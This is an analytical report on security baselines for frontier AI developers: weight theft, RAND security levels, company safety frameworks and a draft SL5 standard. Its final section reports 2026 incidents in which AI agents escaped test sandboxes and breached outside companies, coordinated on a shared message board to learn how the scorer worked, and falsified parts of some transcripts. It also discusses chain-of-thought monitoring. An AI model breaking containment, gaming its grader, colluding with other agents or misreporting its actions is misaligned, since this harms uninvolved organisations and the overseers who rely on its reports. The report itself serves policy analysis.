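# Government-Mandated Security Baselines and Industry-Set Security Controls for AI Developers

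## What is being protected, from whom, and who can set the rules

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet, train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the limit of current capability. They hold files, machines and know-how that criminals and foreign states have reason to steal or tamper with, and much of the harm from a breach could fall on people who never dealt with these companies. Should governments set minimum protections for these assets by law, or should companies set them through their own standards? Can either revise and enforce them fast enough to keep up with attackers?

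### What a thief would take

Model weights are the numbers a model learns during training. They are the product of expensive data, research and computing power (compute), and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to develop it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By comparison, it gives an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). The prices date from 2024, but the gap between training and running costs gives thieves a reason to steal the weights.

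Training infrastructure means the data centres, with their specialised chips, and the software, networks and staff accounts that run them. An intruder there can copy weights or corrupt the training data or the model itself. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of a task force on top-level protection, warned that covert sabotage of this kind might show up only as gradual underperformance. RAND's framework covers theft but not sabotage, so a high level on its scale does not by itself show that a model is safe from tampering.

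A developer cannot revoke stolen model weights the way it can reset a stolen password. The thief can run the model on their own hardware, where the developer can neither monitor its use nor switch it off. Filters and account bans on the developer's servers no longer apply, and the thief can train away the refusals built into the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that thieves would face none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that push developers towards caution.

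RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French developer Mistral in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of outright theft as of December 2025. Thefts may still have occurred, since national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

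### Attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and employees of frontier developers, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct methods of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. They range from guessing passwords and exploiting unpatched software to bribing staff, compromising a supplier, and military takeover. RAND included a method if it found evidence of real use, if most experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for real cases that had stayed secret. Some of the tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

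An attacker can get the weights by any one of these methods, so strong defenses against one do not make up for weak defenses against another. Securing one server achieves little if a less secure copy of the weights is stored elsewhere.

RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and existing infrastructure behind a single operation. Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection a system would need against the class with the same number.

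| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of one operation | One measure at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Logins that need a second proof besides the password |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals seizing an opportunity | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with sensitive access | More than one person must approve sensitive access to weights |
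| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources built over decades | Outside production use, weights sit on a completely isolated network |

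The levels are cumulative, and each involves dozens of measures besides the one in the table. The SL4 example helps the defender because a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while the answers it sends to users are small. If hardware limited output to a hypothetical one megabyte per second, copying out a two-terabyte file would take about 23 days, giving the security team time to notice.

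The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most for policy, because that is where ordinary state espionage begins. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, whereas OC5 covers only their few highest-priority operations. Defence at these levels depends on assuming that some protections will fail. The benchmarks call for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

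Each level combines a goal (the attacker to stop) with a benchmark (the list of measures that experts think would stop them), and the benchmarks are much less certain than the goals. Experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2. They disagreed on SL4 and SL5, with some thinking the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker and others thinking no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A government that copied the SL4 list into law would therefore be adopting one side of an unresolved disagreement. RAND called its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

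American discussions of state threats usually focus on China. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Lohn (2026) argued that China's motives for stealing AI were limited until recently but are now growing, as the best models have become useful for finding software flaws. Anthropic had restricted access to its Mythos model, so a state would have to steal it to learn what it could do. Developers also held thousands of newly found vulnerabilities that were themselves worth stealing. But Lohn called the incentives "mixed" because China has been promoting its own chips and cheap, freely available models that are good enough for many uses, which makes it less dependent on the most advanced American technology.

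A rival can also take some of a model's value without breaking in, by training its own model on the first model's outputs, which is called distillation. Lohn noted that Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic have all accused China of doing this. Securing the weights does little to prevent distillation, because a customer can collect outputs by asking the model many questions.

### Why know-how is harder to contain than a file

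Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems more capable or cheaper to build and run, such as a better training method or a way of cleaning data at scale. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended the framework to cover them. It reports that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A stolen insight can therefore save a rival years of work.

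With input from 20 experts, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Most carry over from the work on weights, but six are new, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder and drawing a secret out of an employee in conversation. The five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same five classes of attacker.

Insights are harder to contain than weights, which can be kept on a few guarded servers behind an interface that never exposes the whole file. An insight is spread across code, documents, chat messages and the memories of the researchers who need it for their work. It may also be small enough to leak in conversation, where no limit on outgoing data would catch it. Experts at the study's workshop pointed out that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of the transformer design behind today's language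 models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

The main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At ISL2 this is an informal habit of sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At ISL4, cryptographic barriers separate the compartments. At ISL5 nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and the measures include travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. Researchers make progress partly by combining ideas from different areas, so compartmentalisation hinders research in a way that locking a server does not. The experts mostly accepted that strong measures were needed and would be disruptive, but disagreed about when the protection was worth the disruption.

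Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately. A stolen insight is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but it can improve every model they build afterwards. Rules to protect weights can specify servers, interfaces and approvals, while rules to protect insights soon extend to hiring, travel and what colleagues may tell each other.

### Where the leading developers stand

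*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter commentary from mid-2026, gives the latest estimate on this scale and puts frontier developers at roughly SL3, based on the author's judgement rather than an inspection. Its most concrete evidence is Anthropic's own risk report of February 2026, which describes one SL4 measure, a rule that only pre-approved programs may run. The report also describes limits on outgoing data, but Anthropic enforces these in the network, whereas SL4 would require enforcement in hardware. The commentary found some signs of similar steps at OpenAI, with less public detail, and weighed all this against a series of reported security lapses.

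If the estimate is right, the leading companies can probably hold off criminal groups and disgruntled employees, but probably not a state agency that makes a standard effort. The estimate should not be generalized to the whole industry, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that security varied between developers and that some had made no public security commitments. Security seems to have improved since May 2025, when Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2. But both estimates are informal, and two such estimates a year apart are weak evidence of a trend.

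### Who can set a baseline

A security control is a specific protective measure, such as two-person approval for access to weights. A security baseline is a minimum set of controls or outcomes that every covered company must meet. The ways of setting a baseline range from entirely voluntary to legally binding.

Company policy is at the voluntary end. Several developers have published safety policies that promise stronger security as their models become more dangerous, often in terms borrowed from RAND. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that promises controls "generally aligned with RAND SL 2", and marks the phrase down as vague. The policy explains that the phrase refers to the level's goals, not its concrete measures. It recommends SL4 for one threshold, on the understanding that the whole field must adopt it, which no company's policy can bring about.

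In a joint industry standard, companies and outside specialists agree on a common text. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), for example, is an attempt to turn the top security level into requirements. Company policies and joint standards both count as industry-set controls because no law compels anyone to follow them.

A government can also set security rules as a customer. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, urges the US government to work with AI companies on a security baseline for the software it buys. A purchasing condition binds only firms that want the contract. Lohn suggested a wider version, in which Congress would require developers to prove that their security is adequate before giving them energy, finance or regulatory relief.

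A mandated baseline is one that a government sets or adopts and can enforce in law. It does not always require a new statute. Lohn pointed to the US Transportation Security Administration, which imposed cybersecurity directives on pipelines and railways under both the Biden and Trump administrations, and thought the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency might be able to do the same for AI. Co-regulation falls between industry standards and direct mandates, with industry drafting the standard and government approving and enforcing it.

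Neither developers nor governments have all the knowledge the job requires. Developers understand their own systems but, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lack the classified threat intelligence governments hold. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) goes further and argues that no company can handle state attackers alone. That claim calls for some caution because three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security assessments and, as the paper discloses, could profit from the recommendations. One of the three also co-wrote RAND's 2024 framework. Still, the budgets in the table independently make the claim plausible.

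Anyone who writes a baseline has to settle the same five matters: wording, revision, checking, enforcement and cost. Wording can be prescriptive, naming the measure a company must use and how, or outcome-based, stating the required result and leaving the means to the company. Rules need revision as threats change, and the revision lag is the time between a change in the threat and the revised rule taking effect. Checking ranges from self-attestation, in which a company signs a statement that it complies, to inspection by outsiders with access to its systems. Enforcement is what happens to a company that falls short, from embarrassment to a lost contract or a fine.

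The interests of companies and the public differ most clearly over how much to spend on security. Part of the harm from stolen weights is an externality, meaning that it falls on people other than the company that lost them. A developer that counts only its own losses therefore has reason to spend much less than the public would want. Gekker and colleagues therefore call for public investment in security measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially.

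## How AI companies set their own security controls

By December 2025, twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks, in which they promise stronger security as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework. Laws in the European Union and California now impose some requirements on these frameworks, but each company still writes, interprets and revises its own.

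### How a framework triggers a security control

Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023. When it rewrote the policy in 2026, it described the original principle as a set of "if-then" commitments. The company names a capability threshold, an ability that would make a stolen or misused model much more dangerous. One example is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. The company then tests its models for signs of that ability. If a model has reached the threshold, the company must have stricter safeguards in place, including stronger protection against theft of the weights.

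Anthropic's first policy specified details of its testing, such as a sixfold safety buffer. In October 2024, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company replaced its fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was still far enough from the threshold. It explained that its most accurate tests changed too often to specify in advance, and that the science could not yet support a precise buffer. Whether a model triggers stronger security therefore depends on an argument that company staff make and executives accept or reject.

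Linking security controls to a model's capabilities spares a company the expense of guarding a harmless model against foreign spies. It also gives the security team a deadline, which Anthropic counts among its policy's successes. But a test can confirm a dangerous ability only after the model exists, when its weights can already be stolen. If the necessary control is a shielded building or a new kind of chip, the company would have had to start work years before the test.

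### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic's policy is worth examining closely because it scored highest when researchers rated all twelve frameworks, and because the company logs changes to it. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table covers the three thresholds where theft of model weights is a main concern.

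| What the model can do | Anthropic's own security plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep its current "ASL-3" protections or better ones | Prevent opportunistic theft, for example through central control of outside applications and software updates |
| Replace the world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind | At least ASL-3 protections, extended to more uses of the model | Security roughly at SL4, depending on the strongest plausible attackers |
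| Replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or plausibly double the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security research; logs of all critical development work, which AI then searches for threats | Security roughly at SL4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation for the lowest threshold but does not guarantee it. It makes no such forecast for the two thresholds that call for SL4. For a fourth threshold, which concerns models that might sabotage the company's work, the main measures are monitoring, code review and limits on what the models can access.

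Anthropic has also redefined the thresholds that call for SL4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) set the automated-research threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. By July the company had switched to the test in the table and decided that AI tools that merely offset a slowdown from other causes would not cross the threshold. In May it rewrote the threshold for new weapons. The model must now replace scarce experts rather than only give significant help, but the weapon need only match the damage of COVID-19 rather than far exceed it. These changes may well improve the definitions, but they also mean that the company can move the point at which its strongest security recommendations apply.

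Anthropic's ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) does not correspond exactly to RAND's SL3, and the two differ most clearly on insiders. RAND designed SL3 to stop attackers including employees with sensitive access. The only insiders ASL-3 originally excluded from the threats it covered were highly sophisticated ones working under a state's influence. In May 2025 Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state has compromised.

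Anthropic's reason was that the weapons threat behind ASL-3 involved large numbers of people getting an unguarded model. In its view, this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft, and few employees could steal the weights anyway. For its automated-research threshold at the time, Anthropic worried mainly that a model would sabotage the company's work from inside. This is reasonable for those threats, but it leaves out a state that wants the model for its own research or cyber operations. Recruiting an employee is an obvious way for such a state to get it.

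The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The assessment needs approval from the board and the Trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. The board also approves changes to the policy, after consulting the Trust.

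Few other companies publish even this much about who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Anthropic 75% for having an executive in charge of risk. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each got 25% for mentioning a related role, and the median across the twelve companies was zero. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Readers can learn which risks concern the company, but not whether anyone there could insist on stronger security when that would delay a product.

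### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures, and to pause if it could not put the required measures in place in time. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment and turned SL4 into a recommendation for the industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research organisation, stressed that Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in place. The change affected the company's future obligations to the public.

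Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem, in which companies acting separately get a worse result than they would by acting together. It argued that if one developer paused to strengthen its protections while others kept going, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

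Even a company with no competitors could not buy everything SL5 requires. Blockchain News reported that Anthropic had cited RAND's view that reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. In the policy itself, Anthropic promises only "moonshot" research into defences against the world's best-resourced attackers.

The collective action argument applies better to pauses than to security. A company that stops training while its rivals continue may lose influence and change little, whereas better security protects a company's weights whatever its rivals do. Still, strong security slows research, and a thief blocked by one developer may steal a similar model from another. The public therefore gains most from one company reaching SL4 when that company is clearly ahead and the thief can't find a similar model elsewhere.

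Anthropic still promises to delay if it has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay would last until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there are such competitors and all of them have strong protections, Anthropic will match those protections, again delaying if necessary. If only one competitor adopts a much better measure at reasonable cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to catch up but not a delay. The company admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

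The danger is that several companies adopt the same reasoning and each waits for the others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warned before the rewrite that companies that measure their risks against competitors' could weaken standards together over time. Anthropic's answer is partly procedural. The company must publish its reasoning, report on its competitors' protections and tell the public when it considers the absolute risk high. These requirements make a weak decision easier to criticise but do not prevent one.

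Anthropic has replaced some firm commitments with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it describes as "not hard commitments" and on which it reports its own progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a goal from February 2026 to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks that would match or beat the outside participants in its reward programme. Anthropic declared the goal complete in October 2026. A goal with a date and a measurable comparison is easier to check than a promise of "appropriate" protection, but this one concerned misuse by customers and provides no evidence about how well the company guards its weights.

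Anthropic then voluntarily delayed training a model, although its new policy no longer clearly required it to do so. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits human intentions) and the security of its weights. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay could be extended if progress was unsatisfactory.

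Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, was replacing outside software with its own, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company supplied that figure, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. But it suggests that a leading developer had a large backlog of weaknesses in 2026.

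The delay is evidence that a company will sometimes give up time for security without a legal order, but it was a single decision that the same executives could have made differently. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepted that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but called the standard it sets for others "still woefully inadequate". Amodei asked for legislation that would block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Anthropic likewise concludes in its policy that outside bodies with authority over all relevant developers would probably be the best way to carry out its recommendations.

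### Joint standards and the SL5 draft

Companies can reduce the competitive problem by agreeing on a common text. The main industry body is the Frontier Model Forum. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) lists its six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2024 the Forum published an account of what safety frameworks usually contain, such as thresholds, protective measures, commitments to pause and rules on who decides. The account helps companies write frameworks with the same parts, but it does not score those frameworks or oblige companies to protect similar models equally well.

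Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 standard is far more detailed. The non-profit task force behind it began work in March 2025. Its technical group has about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. The acknowledgements in the first draft, version 0.1 of March 2026, include the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, though contributors do not necessarily endorse the text. The standard is meant to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and activate it within six months of deciding to.

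The draft starts with the measures that take longest to prepare: secure buildings, chips with the right protections, and a vetted workforce. A company cannot add shielding to a finished data centre or redesign a chip at short notice. Starting with these measures deals with the timing problem in the if-then model, because companies do the slow work before any test shows that they need it.

The standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Many entries leave blanks for each organisation to complete. The overlay fills in some of these and adds guidance for AI developers, so a company that already uses the catalogue can see what is new. Three of the overlay's controls show how demanding SL5 would be.

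The entry on preventing data theft, SC-7(10), requires an organisation to stop information from leaving and to test whether any still can. The overlay applies this to "Weight Enclaves", isolated zones that hold the most sensitive models inside a network with no outside connections. Each enclave has a hardware cap on outgoing data, like the one RAND lists for SL4, which works even if an intruder has taken over the software undetected. To stay under the cap, a company might delete a model's intermediate reasoning before the final answer leaves the enclave.

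The method works only while the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. It also constrains operations, because each enclave must fit within one facility and larger transfers require encrypted physical media. Training a model across several data centres might therefore become impossible or require quite different methods. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question and invite companies to suggest alternatives.

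The dual authorisation control, AC-3(2), requires two people to approve certain commands. The catalogue lets each organisation choose the commands, and the overlay directs it towards operations on sensitive models and the cryptographic keys that protect them. For operations on weights, at least one approver must be a custodian at the highest of five staff sensitivity levels. The system can enforce dual authorisation by splitting a secret between the two approvers, so that neither can act alone.

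Two-person approval fails if both people are working for the attacker, so it depends on PS-3, the control that covers vetting. Staff complete a private version of the background form that the US government uses for security clearances, and the company screens them again every 13 to 18 months, with the most frequent screening at the highest level. The authors concede that private vetting is "inherently limited" and that companies may need classified contracts, shared government information or new legal powers. Gekker and colleagues also list vetting for access to sensitive AI capabilities as an area that needs joint public and private work.

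The third control, SA-4, covers purchasing. When a developer buys AI chips, its contract must specify features such as memory that the host computer cannot read, encrypted links between chips and protection against physical tampering. The chip designer has to include these features before the design goes to the factory, so developers must negotiate years ahead. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still relied on the host processor for some of this protection, and commercial suppliers did not design for physical attacks. A developer therefore cannot meet the requirement until a supplier agrees to build such a chip.

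The draft is more specific than any of the company promises above, but it is voluntary, and each developer decides which of its models need SL5. For the building rules, the company's own security chief or site manager acts as the accrediting authority. The text is also incomplete. It covers only the slow measures, and according to the draft, no available method reliably detects data poisoned by a sophisticated attacker.

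The draft also differs from Anthropic's policy on how much security automated AI research would need. Thiergart and colleagues say a company approaching fully automated research is a primary case for SL5. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 at that threshold, although it wants protection even against teams that leading states support. SL4 would not stop those states' top-priority operations, and a model that could automate AI research would be an obvious top-priority target. A government that wanted to make industry's view a legal baseline would first have to choose between these positions.

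### How far companies kept their promises

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The third commitment was to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues assessed how much public evidence the companies had produced that they were keeping these commitments.

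The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. Three of these covered weight security: cybersecurity practices for weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on who can access the weights. The researchers searched each company's own publications up to 31 December 2024 and did not use leaks, press reports or outside assessments. On each indicator, a company scored one point if they found enough evidence and zero otherwise.

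The average company scored 53% overall, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On model weight security, the average was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Each company was scored on three one-point indicators, so this average implies that the other five together earned about eight of a possible 15 points.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest overall scores, all at least 60%, but one of them, Meta, scored zero on weight security. Members therefore disclosed more overall, but not necessarily anything about how they protect model weights.

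A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. The companies had not promised to publish this information, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might stay silent to avoid helping attackers. Some signatories also had few weights to protect because they largely did not develop models. The evidence ended in 2024, so it does not cover security measures announced since. Still, the study shows that an outsider could not tell whether most companies had kept the promise. The researchers blame this partly on the government, which had set up no way to monitor the commitments. They recommend more precise wording and public evidence of progress, such as a report six months after a company signs.

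The December 2025 rating of safety frameworks measured how much companies had promised. Six researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risk management, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They gave reasons for all 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

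These numbers are low partly because the researchers compared a new field with industries that have had decades to develop their methods. Comparing the companies with each other avoids that problem. A company that adopted the best practice of any peer on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. For the group of criteria that includes protection against theft, the median was 21%, and a company combining its peers' best practices would also have scored 54%. Most companies could therefore have promised much more by copying one another.

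The researchers also found that some companies had weakened commitments when revising their frameworks, without clear justification. Outsiders can at least see such changes in Anthropic's log, including its wider exclusion of insiders. If a company keeps no log, readers have to compare versions to find out whether it has dropped a promise. Anthropic's 34% predates the February 2026 rewrite, so we can't tell from it whether the current policy is better or worse.

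The SaferAI team warned that its scores recorded whether a framework contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company carried it out. Neither study involved inspecting servers or testing companies' defences. Both could therefore underrate a developer with excellent security but a short policy, or overrate one with detailed documents but careless staff.

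## What the security failures of 2026 showed about company controls

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) at several frontier developers went beyond the limits of their tests and broke into other companies' systems. The developers' accounts of these incidents show more about how their controls work in practice than their published policies do.

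### OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach

The most serious case began in July, when OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks in which a model must find and exploit a software flaw. OpenAI left off some of the safeguards in its public products to measure the models' full abilities. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers, with no direct internet access. But they could all reach an internal server that supplied software packages and was connected to the internet.

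The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They left one another messages on the shared server and got online through previously unknown flaws in it. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the platform's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

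Two staff members from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), estimated that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

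OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier, as its own chronology shows.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders handling a related incident in July still did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
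| 5 July | The shared server had crashed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the server, removed shared credentials and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the test and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

The isolation failed because every sandbox depended on one shared service, and the limits on outbound traffic failed because that service could reach outside networks. But the first three warnings came before the attack on Hugging Face, so better detection alone would not have been enough. OpenAI also needed a rule about who must be told of such a warning and when a test must stop. Most published safety frameworks are vague on this point, and whoever was on call made the decision to continue.

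OpenAI already had software that monitored models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, but did not run it on these tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although only on a small scale. A company that relied on transcripts alone could miss some of what its agents did.

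METR's independence had limits. OpenAI kept its own investigation process and planned repairs outside the scope of METR's investigation, and it could redact non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its judgements during drafting, though it stood by its conclusions. The chronology of missed warnings therefore depends on OpenAI's own account. A company has little reason to invent such failures, so that part of the account is more believable than OpenAI's estimate of how well the new monitoring would have worked.

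Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and published a notice on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably involved, and it said so publicly on 21 July. OpenAI disclosed this quickly once it knew, but its staff had first seen agents reaching the internet without permission eight weeks earlier.

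### One misconfiguration at several developers

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which its Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated to April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All the incidents involved test environments run by Irregular, the security firm whose staff co-wrote *AI Security Priorities*.

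Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the models did not have to bypass any control to get online. In the most serious incident, a model extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic found the incidents on 23 and 24 July, began notifying the victims on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed the incidents.

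The missing controls were simple. Nobody had properly checked that the environment was sealed before the tests began, and nobody was watching the runs closely enough to step in. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration itself. The models' task in these tests was to break into computers, with the usual safeguards reduced, yet the tests had less protection than the two layers RAND calls for around model weights at SL3.

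Anthropic had recently made security a company-wide priority. From April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and it set its own computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. It later said that this work had not covered evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. Anthropic also said that its internal security had not contributed to the incidents, because they happened in someone else's environment. That fairly describes where the fault lay, but Anthropic chose the tester and supplied models without their usual safeguards.

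Meta confirmed in early August that one of its models had also hacked an outside company, after The Information reported it (Fortune, 2026). In Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a spokesperson for Irregular called this the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed. Meta said it was investigating but gave few details.

Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Irregular told Google about the breaches in late July, but Google made them public only in September, when The Wall Street Journal asked about them. According to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026), Google thought public disclosure unnecessary because the model had done no damage and had stopped when it recognised its mistake. Google did inform the three companies and the federal authorities. It compared the episode to a bug bounty,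 in which a company invites outsiders to test its systems and rewards them for reporting security flaws, but these three companies had issued no such invitation.

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Irregular regarded the breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as one issue. The OpenAI case must be separate from the Hugging Face breach, which started in OpenAI's own test environment. The other three developers are unusually easy to compare because they used the same vendor, had the same error and learned of it at about the same time. Anthropic disclosed its breach within a week, while Google took about seven weeks and acted only under pressure from a newspaper. Under a voluntary system, how soon the public hears about a breach depends heavily on the company involved.

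Detection in these cases also depended heavily on earlier disclosures. Hugging Face's notice prompted OpenAI to get in touch, and OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's review. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, around the time Irregular alerted other developers. If Hugging Face had not noticed the attack, several of these breaches might still be unknown.

### Fast repairs of old weaknesses

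The case for leaving controls to companies rests on how they responded to these failures. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the main model involved on 25 July. On 18 August, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, and said the work had caused significant cost and delay.

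OpenAI also wrote new rules. High-risk tests now need two separate layers of network isolation, so that one compromised service doesn't open a way out. The rules require chain-of-thought monitoring when models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the breach, use tools in tests or reinforcement learning. If responders cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This addresses the mistake of 27 June. OpenAI published the rules about five weeks after admitting its role, far faster than most legislatures could act.

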